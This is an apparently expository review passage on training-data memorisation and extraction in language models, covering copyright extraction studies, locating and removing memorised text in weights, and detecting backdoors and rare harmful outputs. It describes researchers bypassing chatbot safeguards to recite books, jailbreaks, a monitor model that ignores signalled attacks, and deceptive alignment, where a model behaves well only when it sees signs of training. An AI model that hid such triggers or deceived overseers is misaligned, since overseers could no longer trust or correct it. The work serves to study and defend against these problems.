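Commercial systems add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and users can't see the model's probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of these systems in August and September 2025. They gave each one a short opening, usually the first sentence or two of a book, and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed theirs.

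The table shows the best results for the first Harry Potter book. Ahmed and colleagues counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order.

| System | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 2.44 |
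| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 produced most of the first chapter and then refused to continue, so it may have memorised more than one chapter.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel that came out on 31 July 2025, after all four systems had finished training, and none of them could continue its opening. Extraction of one older book, *The Duchess War*, also failed on all four, although the book is in Books3.

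### Memorised text or predictable text?

Hartmann and colleagues warned against mistaking text that a model could have guessed for text it has memorised. A prompt can also supply the text. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence can do so whether or not it trained on that sentence.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs with OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Using greedy decoding, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate estimated from the unseen passages was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%,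 and the one unseen passage that the model reproduced turned out to be in the training data.

They also turned such comparisons into a statistical test. The researcher calculates the probability of a candidate passage and of N similar passages that the model has not seen, called controls, and then computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

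If the candidate were another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 99 controls, it would beat all of them 1% of the time, so a researcher who claims memorisation only in that case will be wrong about at most 1% of unseen passages. Exposure is the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, where the controls are the numbers that could have been planted. These controls are ideal for canaries because the planted number was chosen at random, whereas the quality of controls for ordinary text depends on how closely they match the candidate.

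Such controls can show that a method is faulty. Researchers had previously searched for a short prompt that makes a model output a target sentence, and taken finding one as evidence that the model had memorised the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to output a famous quotation by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got it to output a sentence that a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

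The same problem is at issue in a dispute over another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Its researchers fine-tuned commercial models and reported that these could then reproduce up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers also generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains, and counted matches from anywhere in the book. Each prompt included a detailed summary of the excerpt, which could give away some of its wording.

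Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Rando and Tramèr had already shown that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, by using it to extract *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. But the 85–90% figure needs a control, such as the same procedure on books the models have never seen. According to Cooper, the paper doesn't include one, so nobody can tell how much of the figure reflects memorisation.

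### Text that is memorised but out of reach

Extraction rates also miss much of the text that models memorise. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Those figures depend on the model, the prompts and the method of choosing tokens. A model may reproduce a passage when given one prompt but not another, as the longer prefixes for *Beloved* showed. An extraction rate is therefore a lower bound on memorisation, if the researchers have excluded predictable text.

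Cooper and colleagues estimated how large the missing part can be. They compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, using 50-token suffixes. For each pair, they set the threshold for memorisation at the highest probability of any suffix in the author's own prose in the later book. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to reach the same 95% chance. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

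The 68.5% figure is less certain than the 12.3% figure because the threshold comes from a single control book, and a more predictable book would have raised the threshold. The researchers also removed quotations of older works from the controls, which is reasonable but lowers the threshold. Still, 55.6% of the book counts as memorised even if each suffix must exceed the threshold by a factor of 100,000.

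These suffixes are easy to check but hard to find, like the secrets in the deeper near-miss classifiers. But a search that follows several continuations at once can find some low-probability suffixes with about as much computation as 20 samples take, because a language model gives useful information about each partial answer.

### Random strings seen once and many times

Random strings give the clearest evidence about the effect of repetition, because no other text can help a model predict them. Carlini and colleagues extracted a canary after adding one copy of it to the small news collection, but the model trained on the whole collection many times. In a test with a tenth of the collection, the canary's exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three. The exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then fluctuated and sometimes fell while the model trained on other text.

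Memorisation therefore depends on the amount of other training text as well as the number of copies. In a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences, four copies of a canary were enough for complete memorisation. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests words as people write emails, was trained on over a billion sequences. A canary that appeared only once showed no sign of memorisation, and even 10,000 copies raised the exposure to only 10, which puts a canary in the top thousandth of the candidates. Some of these canaries had three unknown words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so an attacker would still have had at least about a billion candidates to try.

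Natural text shows a similar pattern. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data. In the membership inference experiment by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, the model trained on each text only once, and the texts were impractical to extract. A random string that occurs once in a very large dataset will probably be impractical to extract too.

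Each classifier trained on every one of its 16 secrets probably tens of thousands of times, so lack of repetition can't explain why secret strings are hard to extract from classifiers. An attacker could very likely extract a canary from a language model of similar size after far fewer repetitions, because the model would give the attacker a probability for every digit.

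## Can memorised text be found in a language model's weights?

The attacks on language models recovered text by making the models produce it. A researcher might instead look for the text in the weights. This could help a company delete a private address from a model, or discover memorised text that nobody has thought to prompt for.

Researchers who want to delete a known address from a model can run the model on it and see which parts of the network respond. To discover an unknown address, they have to read it out of the weights, as the weight-reader tried to do with secret strings. Nearly all research on where models store memorised content is about locating content that the researchers already have.

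### A few neurons for each mislabelled image

Much of the early work used image classifiers, and many researchers believed that most memorisation happened in the last layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by making networks memorise wrong labels for 10% of the training images.

Researchers reset one layer of a trained network to its random starting weights, kept the other layers fixed, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images from its original training set their wrong labels. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that most memorisation happens before the last layer.

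Maini and colleagues then took one image at a time and switched off the neurons that mattered most for classifying it until the network's answer changed. (In these networks, a "neuron" usually means a channel, the output of one small filter across the whole image.) They had to switch off 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The important neurons were scattered over many layers. These neurons need not contain the picture, since the network had to memorise only its label.

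In another experiment, the researchers chose before training which neurons would memorise each image. Some neurons were always on, and each training image had a few others that were on only when the network trained on that image. Switching off the image-specific neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on training images that kept their original labels fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and most of the images the network now got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Developers have to use this method during training, so it can't locate what a model trained without it has memorised.

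*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) describes similar experiments with wrong labels in 12 text-classification tasks, where the layers involved in memorisation also depended on the task.

### Facts injected at known locations

When a language model memorises a passage in ordinary training, nobody knows where in the weights it is stored, so it is hard to tell whether a localisation method works. Researchers have often tested these methods by editing the weights at the proposed location and checking whether the model's answer changed. But an edit can change an answer even if the information was stored somewhere else.

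In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) solved this problem by choosing the location themselves. They collected definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used language models trained on older text. They trained a separate copy of the model on each definition, changing only the weights attached to a small random set of neurons. They then tested whether five methods could find those neurons.

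Hard Concrete, the best method overall, learns which neurons the model can do without while still giving the definition a high probability, and selects the remaining neurons. In one test, the researchers changed 0.1% of the neurons in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Hard Concrete found 46% of the changed neurons when it selected 0.1% of all neurons, and 82% when it selected 0.5%. Random selection would have found 0.1% and 0.5% of them.

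This is good evidence that the method can locate a known sentence, at least when training has forced the sentence into a few neurons. Chang and colleagues also tested passages that models had memorised through ordinary training, which has no such restriction. They used Hard Concrete to choose 0.5% of the neurons for each passage and switched them off. The same model forgot 57.7% of the passage's memorised tokens on average, but it also recalled other memorised passages less well, so the neurons were important for the passage but not specific to it.

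All five methods need the passage as an input, because they measure how the model responds to it. They can't find a passage the researcher doesn't already have.

### Recall that uses general language ability

Researchers have also disagreed about which components to examine. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Chang and colleagues searched only the MLPs, while *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) identified one attention head in a model with 125 million parameters. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) examined only attention. These results need not conflict, since a study of one type of component can't find memorisation in the other.

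Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, questioned whether memorised text has a dedicated location. They continued training two copies of the same model on nearly identical data, inserting new passages into the data for only one copy and using the other as a control.

The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages, so general language ability was enough for those. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal activity from the memorising model into the control. Copying the activity at the end of the last layer made the control produce the next memorised token 85% of the time. But copying the activity at any single layer almost never made it produce four memorised tokens in a row, so no single layer's response to the prompt was enough to reproduce a passage.

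Huang and colleagues also tested whether the control model's own components could help produce the memorised text. They gave one of its MLPs or attention blocks the input that the corresponding component had received in the memorising model. In most layers, this worked more than half as often as copying the component's output directly. In a few early layers, it worked only about 30% as often, which suggests that those layers stored more of the memorised information. They conclude that a model stores some information about a passage and fills in the rest with general language ability. This would explain why the models usually memorised normal passages better than shuffled ones. However, the models also memorised parts of the shuffled passages, so general language ability can't explain all of the memorisation. The copying experiments used models with only 160 million parameters, and larger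 models may differ.

If recall depends on shared components, it should be hard to remove a passage without damaging other abilities. Huang and colleagues tested three removal methods on a small model that had memorised 50-token passages. The first trained the model to make each passage less likely, the second did this while changing only a few weights, and the third switched off selected neurons. They then tried about 1,000 variations on each prompt, replacing words with similar ones or changing where the prompt started and stopped.

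With the first two methods, the researchers could recover 22% of passages in full using the original prompts and 56% using the variations. Some of the increase may come from the large number of attempts, and some of the prompts included up to 20 tokens of the passage itself. Still, a developer who tested only the original prompts would have overestimated how much the methods had removed. Switching off neurons left less to recover, but the model often responded to the altered prompts with repetitive text.

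### Separating memorised text by curvature

The methods tested by Chang and colleagues start from a particular passage. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked instead for parts of the weights that a model uses for memorised text in general. Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If training has reached a point where the slope is close to zero, then moving the weights θ a small distance ε in a direction v changes the loss to about

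$$L(\theta+\varepsilon v)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and vᵀHv is the curvature in direction v.

Earlier work found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved in some directions, because a small change to the weights can undo the memorisation. But these directions differ between examples. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and 0 for the others, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that supports a shared skill might have a curvature of 1 for every example, so its average is 1. Directions used for memorisation therefore look flatter than directions used for shared skills when curvature is averaged over a lot of text.

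A large model has too many weights to calculate H in full, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It splits a weight matrix W into components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

Here v_j is a pattern in the numbers entering the matrix, and μ_j measures how strongly that pattern appears on average. u_i is a pattern in the numbers leaving the matrix, and λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to it. The coefficient C_ij measures how strongly the matrix turns the input pattern into the output pattern. A component has low curvature if its input pattern is rare or its output pattern usually has little effect on the loss.

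The researchers estimated these quantities from about 20 million tokens of text, without marking which passages the model had memorised. They then edited MLP matrices in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, a smaller relative of OLMo 2 32B. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero.

### What the edit removed

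Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on 48-token continuations of passages from its training data and on the last eight tokens of famous quotations. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* that uses examples of the text to be removed, and with a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD also splits a matrix into components, but ranks them by size and uses no text. The table includes perplexity on ordinary text, which is lower when the model predicts better. A perplexity of 19 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

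| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

None of the methods used the quotations, so the second column shows how well each one removed memorised text that it hadn't targeted. BalancedSubnet did much worse on them than the other two. The curvature edit had little advantage over SVD on this model, so recitation can be suppressed in bulk without sorting by curvature. In a model with 1 billion parameters, though, the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

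The curvature edit also required some known memorised text, which Merullo and colleagues used to decide which layers to edit. They hope that a better understanding of the models will make this unnecessary.

Some memorised text survived. When the researchers used prompts that started and stopped at different points, as Huang and colleagues had done, the average length of the longest exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. The researchers don't claim to have erased the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

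### What the edit damaged

The edit affected some abilities much more than others.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Its recall of common facts, such as the largest city in a country, barely changed, while its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

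Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorised individual sums or does arithmetic with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Either way, a low-curvature component isn't necessarily part of a memorised passage, since rare facts and specialised skills also depend on such components. Curvature also separates memorised text from ordinary text only partially. In the inputs to one layer's MLP, the half of the patterns with the lowest curvature appeared only 23% more strongly for memorised text than for ordinary text.

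An auditor could use the method to reduce recitation without a list of everything the model recites. But the method doesn't turn a component back into words, so the auditor wouldn't know what the model had memorised.

Curvature has a similar limitation in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses curvature with respect to the images instead of the weights. During training, the curvature for training images eventually separates from that for other images, which indicates that the model has started to memorise. This method doesn't require generating any images, but it doesn't show how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

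### Finding documents that could replace the training data

A different approach starts from the weights and tries to infer what kind of text produced them. The reconstruction attacks on image classifiers don't carry over directly to text, because tokens can't be changed gradually as pixel values can. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore searched existing public documents.

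Their method needs the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning, along with some details of the training procedure. Many developers release both versions of a model but not the fine-tuning data. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ_f the fine-tuned ones, and let g(x) be the small change that training on document x would make to the original weights. The researchers look for a set of documents B that makes

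$$\sum_{x\in B} g(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

as large as possible. This favours documents that would move the weights in the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. For example, if fine-tuning changed two weights by (3, 1), a document that would change them by (1, 0) scores 3 and one that would change them by (−1, 0) scores −3.

The fine-tuned model labels each document, and the method uses only the last layer's gradients to save computation. Choosing the documents with the highest scores gave poor results, probably because they were too similar. The researchers therefore added documents one at a time, taking account of those they had already chosen. They also repeated the calculation at points between the two sets of weights, because the best direction can change during training.

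They tested the method on versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify text. They chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new classifier on those 1,000, and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia entries (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
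| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selection clearly used information from the weights, since it beat random selection on all three tasks. The fine-tuned model's labels also contributed a lot to accuracy. A news classifier trained on random Wikipedia passages with those labels still reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing.

None of this recovers the original text, because the method selects passages only from Wikipedia and the training data consisted of news articles and film reviews. The selected passages were useful substitutes for the training data, but they were only slightly closer to it in meaning than random passages were. On a measure of the distance between two sets of texts, random passages scored 1.11 for the news task and selected ones scored 1.07. In a separate check, replacing all the selected passages with real training examples reduced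 the distance to 0.685.

Morris and colleagues also considered what would happen if the true training documents had leaked into the public collection. As the leaked share rose, accuracy and similarity to the original data improved, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might be able to locate the real documents this way. But a random selection would contain more real documents too, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the method can distinguish them from the rest. Distinguishing them would be a form of membership inference, not extraction.

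### Does a model contain the works it has memorised?

Courts have had to consider whether a model contains a work even though nobody can point to where it is stored. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled in a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs it was trained on. Both were first-instance decisions, which higher courts can overturn. The facts also differed, since ChatGPT could output the lyrics in the German case in response to simple prompts. *The Files are in the Computer*, which deals with US law, proposes that a model has memorised a work, and is therefore legally a copy of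 it, if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model. Under this test, which doesn't require locating the text in the weights, Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of the first Harry Potter book.

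## Can a hidden behaviour be detected without finding its trigger?

People who check AI models for safety usually care less about what a model has memorised than about whether it would ever do something harmful. Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code in every test but would insert a security flaw for one particular customer. The most direct way to discover this is to find a request that triggers it. More generally, given a context in which a model behaves well, the task is to find a related one in which it behaves badly. Safety researchers call this problem eliciting bad contexts.

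The secret-string puzzle is a small version of this problem. The researchers who posed the larger problem in January 2025 assume that somebody can recognise bad behaviour when they see it, so candidates are easy to check, as they are in the puzzle. But they expect that finding one will require white-box access.

A solution would have uses beyond auditing. A company might use one AI model to watch another for attacks, and the watching model might ignore any attack that carries a certain signal. Finding the contexts in which the watching model fails would reveal the signal. The search could be useful even if it took a lot of compute, since a developer could run it occasionally and use the results to train a classifier that takes little compute to run.

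### Doesn't every model have a bad input?

Almost any language model produces a harmful output on some input, called a bad context. Attackers find such inputs, known as jailbreaks, by searching for text that gets a model past its safety training. One critic of the bad-contexts problem cited evidence that an attacker who controls the numbers representing a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Attackers who can only choose ordinary text have less control but still succeed. If one bad context is enough for a model to count as misaligned, practically every model is misaligned.

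The researchers who posed the problem accept that jailbreaks complicate it. They still think a model that an attacker forces into bad behaviour differs from one that would behave badly by itself, but they don't have a precise definition of the difference. The critic suggested looking for long runs of bad actions, such as a plan to seize power, instead of single bad outputs. The researchers replied that this might be part of the answer, but that a strong jailbreak could also start a long run. They would also want the definition to cover the inputs, so that a model passes if it is unlikely to behave badly on inputs that nobody chose as an attack.

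This changes the question from whether a bad input exists to how likely one is. It also suggests that an auditor might learn something useful without producing the input.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A trigger has no effect until someone uses it, so a monitor could examine each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach as a game between an attacker and a defender. The players use functions that map strings of n bits to 0 or 1 and belong to a fixed class, such as decision trees of a certain size.

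1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can inspect and run the function, and has to say which pair it is.

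The backdoored function has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\right]\le\varepsilon,\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The hidden behaviour must change the answer on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ.

The attacker has to choose the original function f before seeing the trigger, which gives the defender a chance. Suppose every function in the class accepts exactly one 64-bit string, and the inputs are uniformly random. Then f almost certainly rejects the trigger, so the backdoored function has to accept it. The defender can win almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the function accepts its input.

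If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could choose an f that accepts only the trigger and an f* that accepts only some other random string. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a function that accepts one random string, together with an unrelated input that it rejects, so they could only guess which function they had.

### Defence by relearning

A defender with unlimited computing power can use the suspicious function to label a batch of random inputs, learn a new function from those labels, and compare the two functions on the suspicious input. If they disagree, the input may be a trigger. The batch has to be small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the output. If the backdoor changes the output on a fraction ε of inputs, then with batches of about 1/(5ε) inputs, at most one batch in five contains such an input. The defender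 repeats the process with new batches and takes a majority vote.

Christiano and colleagues proved that this is the best possible method, up to a constant factor. If d is the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way), the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides the constant. For example, suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million. Each batch can contain about two million inputs, and the proof gives the defender a success rate of about 99.85%, if there are enough votes.

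The defence works because the backdoored answer, like a memorised label, cannot be inferred from the function's other answers. It fails when the original function's answers cannot be inferred from one another either. For example, if the only inputs that ever occur are d strings with random labels, a defender cannot tell which label the attacker has changed.

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so a practical defence needs a faster one. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a fast algorithm, given random labelled examples, nearly always produces a function with an error rate as low as the user requests. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class also has a fast defence, provided ε is small enough. They also proved that some classes have a fast defence but no fast learning algorithm, in a theoretical setting where programs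 can read from an enormous table of random bits.

### Looking at how a function reached its answer

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result leads either to another check or to a leaf, which gives the final 0 or 1. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k).

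Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the backdoored tree. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs. If the backdoor changes at most a fraction 2^(−40) of the answers, then j + k is at least 40, so at least one of the leaves is 20 or more questions deep. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most about 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

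This defence takes a single run of the tree and no learning. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like to find similar defences for other kinds of function, but checking each part separately for unusual activity may not be enough. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input, even though each gate in the altered formula receives every possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time.

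Recognising a trigger when it is used is easier than finding it in advance, because whoever uses it must include it in the input. An auditor searching for a 64-bit trigger faces 2^64 possibilities, while a monitor has to judge only the one string it receives. But the monitor must act before the output does any harm. Under cryptographic assumptions, some planted backdoors are also provably undetectable by any fast method, in some cases even one that is given the trigger.

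Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), cautions in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the results are useful only to the extent that the analogy holds. The attacker's trigger in the game is random, whereas the conditions for bad behaviour in a deceptive model would come from the training data and the design of the network. Relearning is a doubtful defence against a deceptive model, because the new function comes from a learning process similar to the one that produced the problem.

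### Why sampling fails for rare behaviours

An auditor could estimate how often a hidden behaviour would occur without finding an input that triggers it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this low probability estimation. The auditor specifies a distribution of inputs and a property of the output, then estimates the probability that a random input drawn from it produces an output with that property.

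The 16 secrets among 2^64 strings give a rate of about 9 in 10^19, which is far too low to measure by sampling. A trillion random strings would have less than one chance in a million of including a secret, so the count would almost certainly be zero, as it would for a network with no secrets. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take about a hundred times as many runs as finding one secret.

Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of estimator that try to do better. The first kind uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the behaviour more common, then corrects for the difference:

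$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here p is the original distribution, M(x) is the token the model ranks first after the input x, and t is the target token. If q makes an input a million times as common as it is under p, each time it appears counts as a millionth of an occurrence.

One importance sampling method, ITGIS, chooses each token of the input independently. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit on average, makes the tokens that raise it more likely to be chosen, and repeats this with the new distribution. Another method, MHIS, takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's logit. It can find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses, such as when an output appears only if the last two tokens are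 the same.

Both methods return an estimate of zero unless they find at least one input that produces the target, so they can fail for the same reasons as a search for a secret string.

### Estimating without an example

The second kind of estimator, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. It measures the model's activity on ordinary random inputs and calculates how often more extreme activity would occur. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the target's logit would be the highest.

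Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the numbers that enter the model's final layer. For each of n random inputs, it splits these numbers into a part a that lies along a chosen direction and a remainder b. It then combines every a with every b, and estimates the probability as the share of combinations that would produce the target:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Bigl|\{(i,j): a_i+b_j \text{ would produce } t\}\Bigr|$$

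With 65,536 real inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method chooses the two parts to be uncorrelated, but it also assumes they are independent, which is a stronger condition and may not hold.

Wu and Hilton tested the estimators on small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, English words and pieces of Python code. For each kind of input and each model, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times.

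Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. GLD was barely better than giving the same well-chosen guess for every token. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

### What happens to the rarest events

This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, their loss is

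$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and many of the estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have those probabilities in a real audit.

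Parulekar and Liu repeated the tests without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also tried a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target. It discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

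When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer that bias, despite more false alarms. Neither method guarantees that its artificial activations correspond to real inputs, and the new method's estimates were sometimes far too low because the fitted distribution was wrong in the tails.

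All of these tests concern single tokens, but a harmful action usually takes many. Wu and Hilton suggest that an auditor could define a complex behaviour by asking a second model about the output, such as whether the code contains a bug. To look for deceptive alignment, they would choose a distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

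### Estimators and the secret strings

The write-up of the secret-string experiments mentions running ITGIS, MHIS and GLD to estimate how often a random string scores at least as high as the weakest secret, but it reports no results. The results would be informative because the estimates could be compared with the true rate, which an exhaustive check gives. If the strings in the search experiments had 28 bits, as the figures suggest, the true rate for a network that accepts only the secrets is about 6 in 100 million, which is within the range Wu and Hilton tested.

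ITGIS and MHIS would probably return zero for many of the deeper near-miss networks. Wu and Hilton adapted MHIS from GCG, which was one of the weaker methods in the secret-string experiment.

GLD has a different problem. Suppose a network's logits on random strings follow a bell curve with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, while the secrets have logits of 5. The curve implies that about 3 random strings in 10^14 have logits above 5. A network that has no secrets but behaves identically on ordinary strings would give the same estimate. An estimator that uses only logits on random strings therefore can't distinguish the two networks, and would need more information from the weights to detect the secrets.

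### Estimating without running the network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) presents a method for calculating, one layer at a time, how a network transforms a whole distribution of inputs. The method uses only the network's weights and a description of the inputs.

A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and it multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8. The sum also follows the standard bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After ReLU, the neuron's average output is

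$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399$$

where Z is the sum. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.006, while this calculation is exact and uses no inputs at all.

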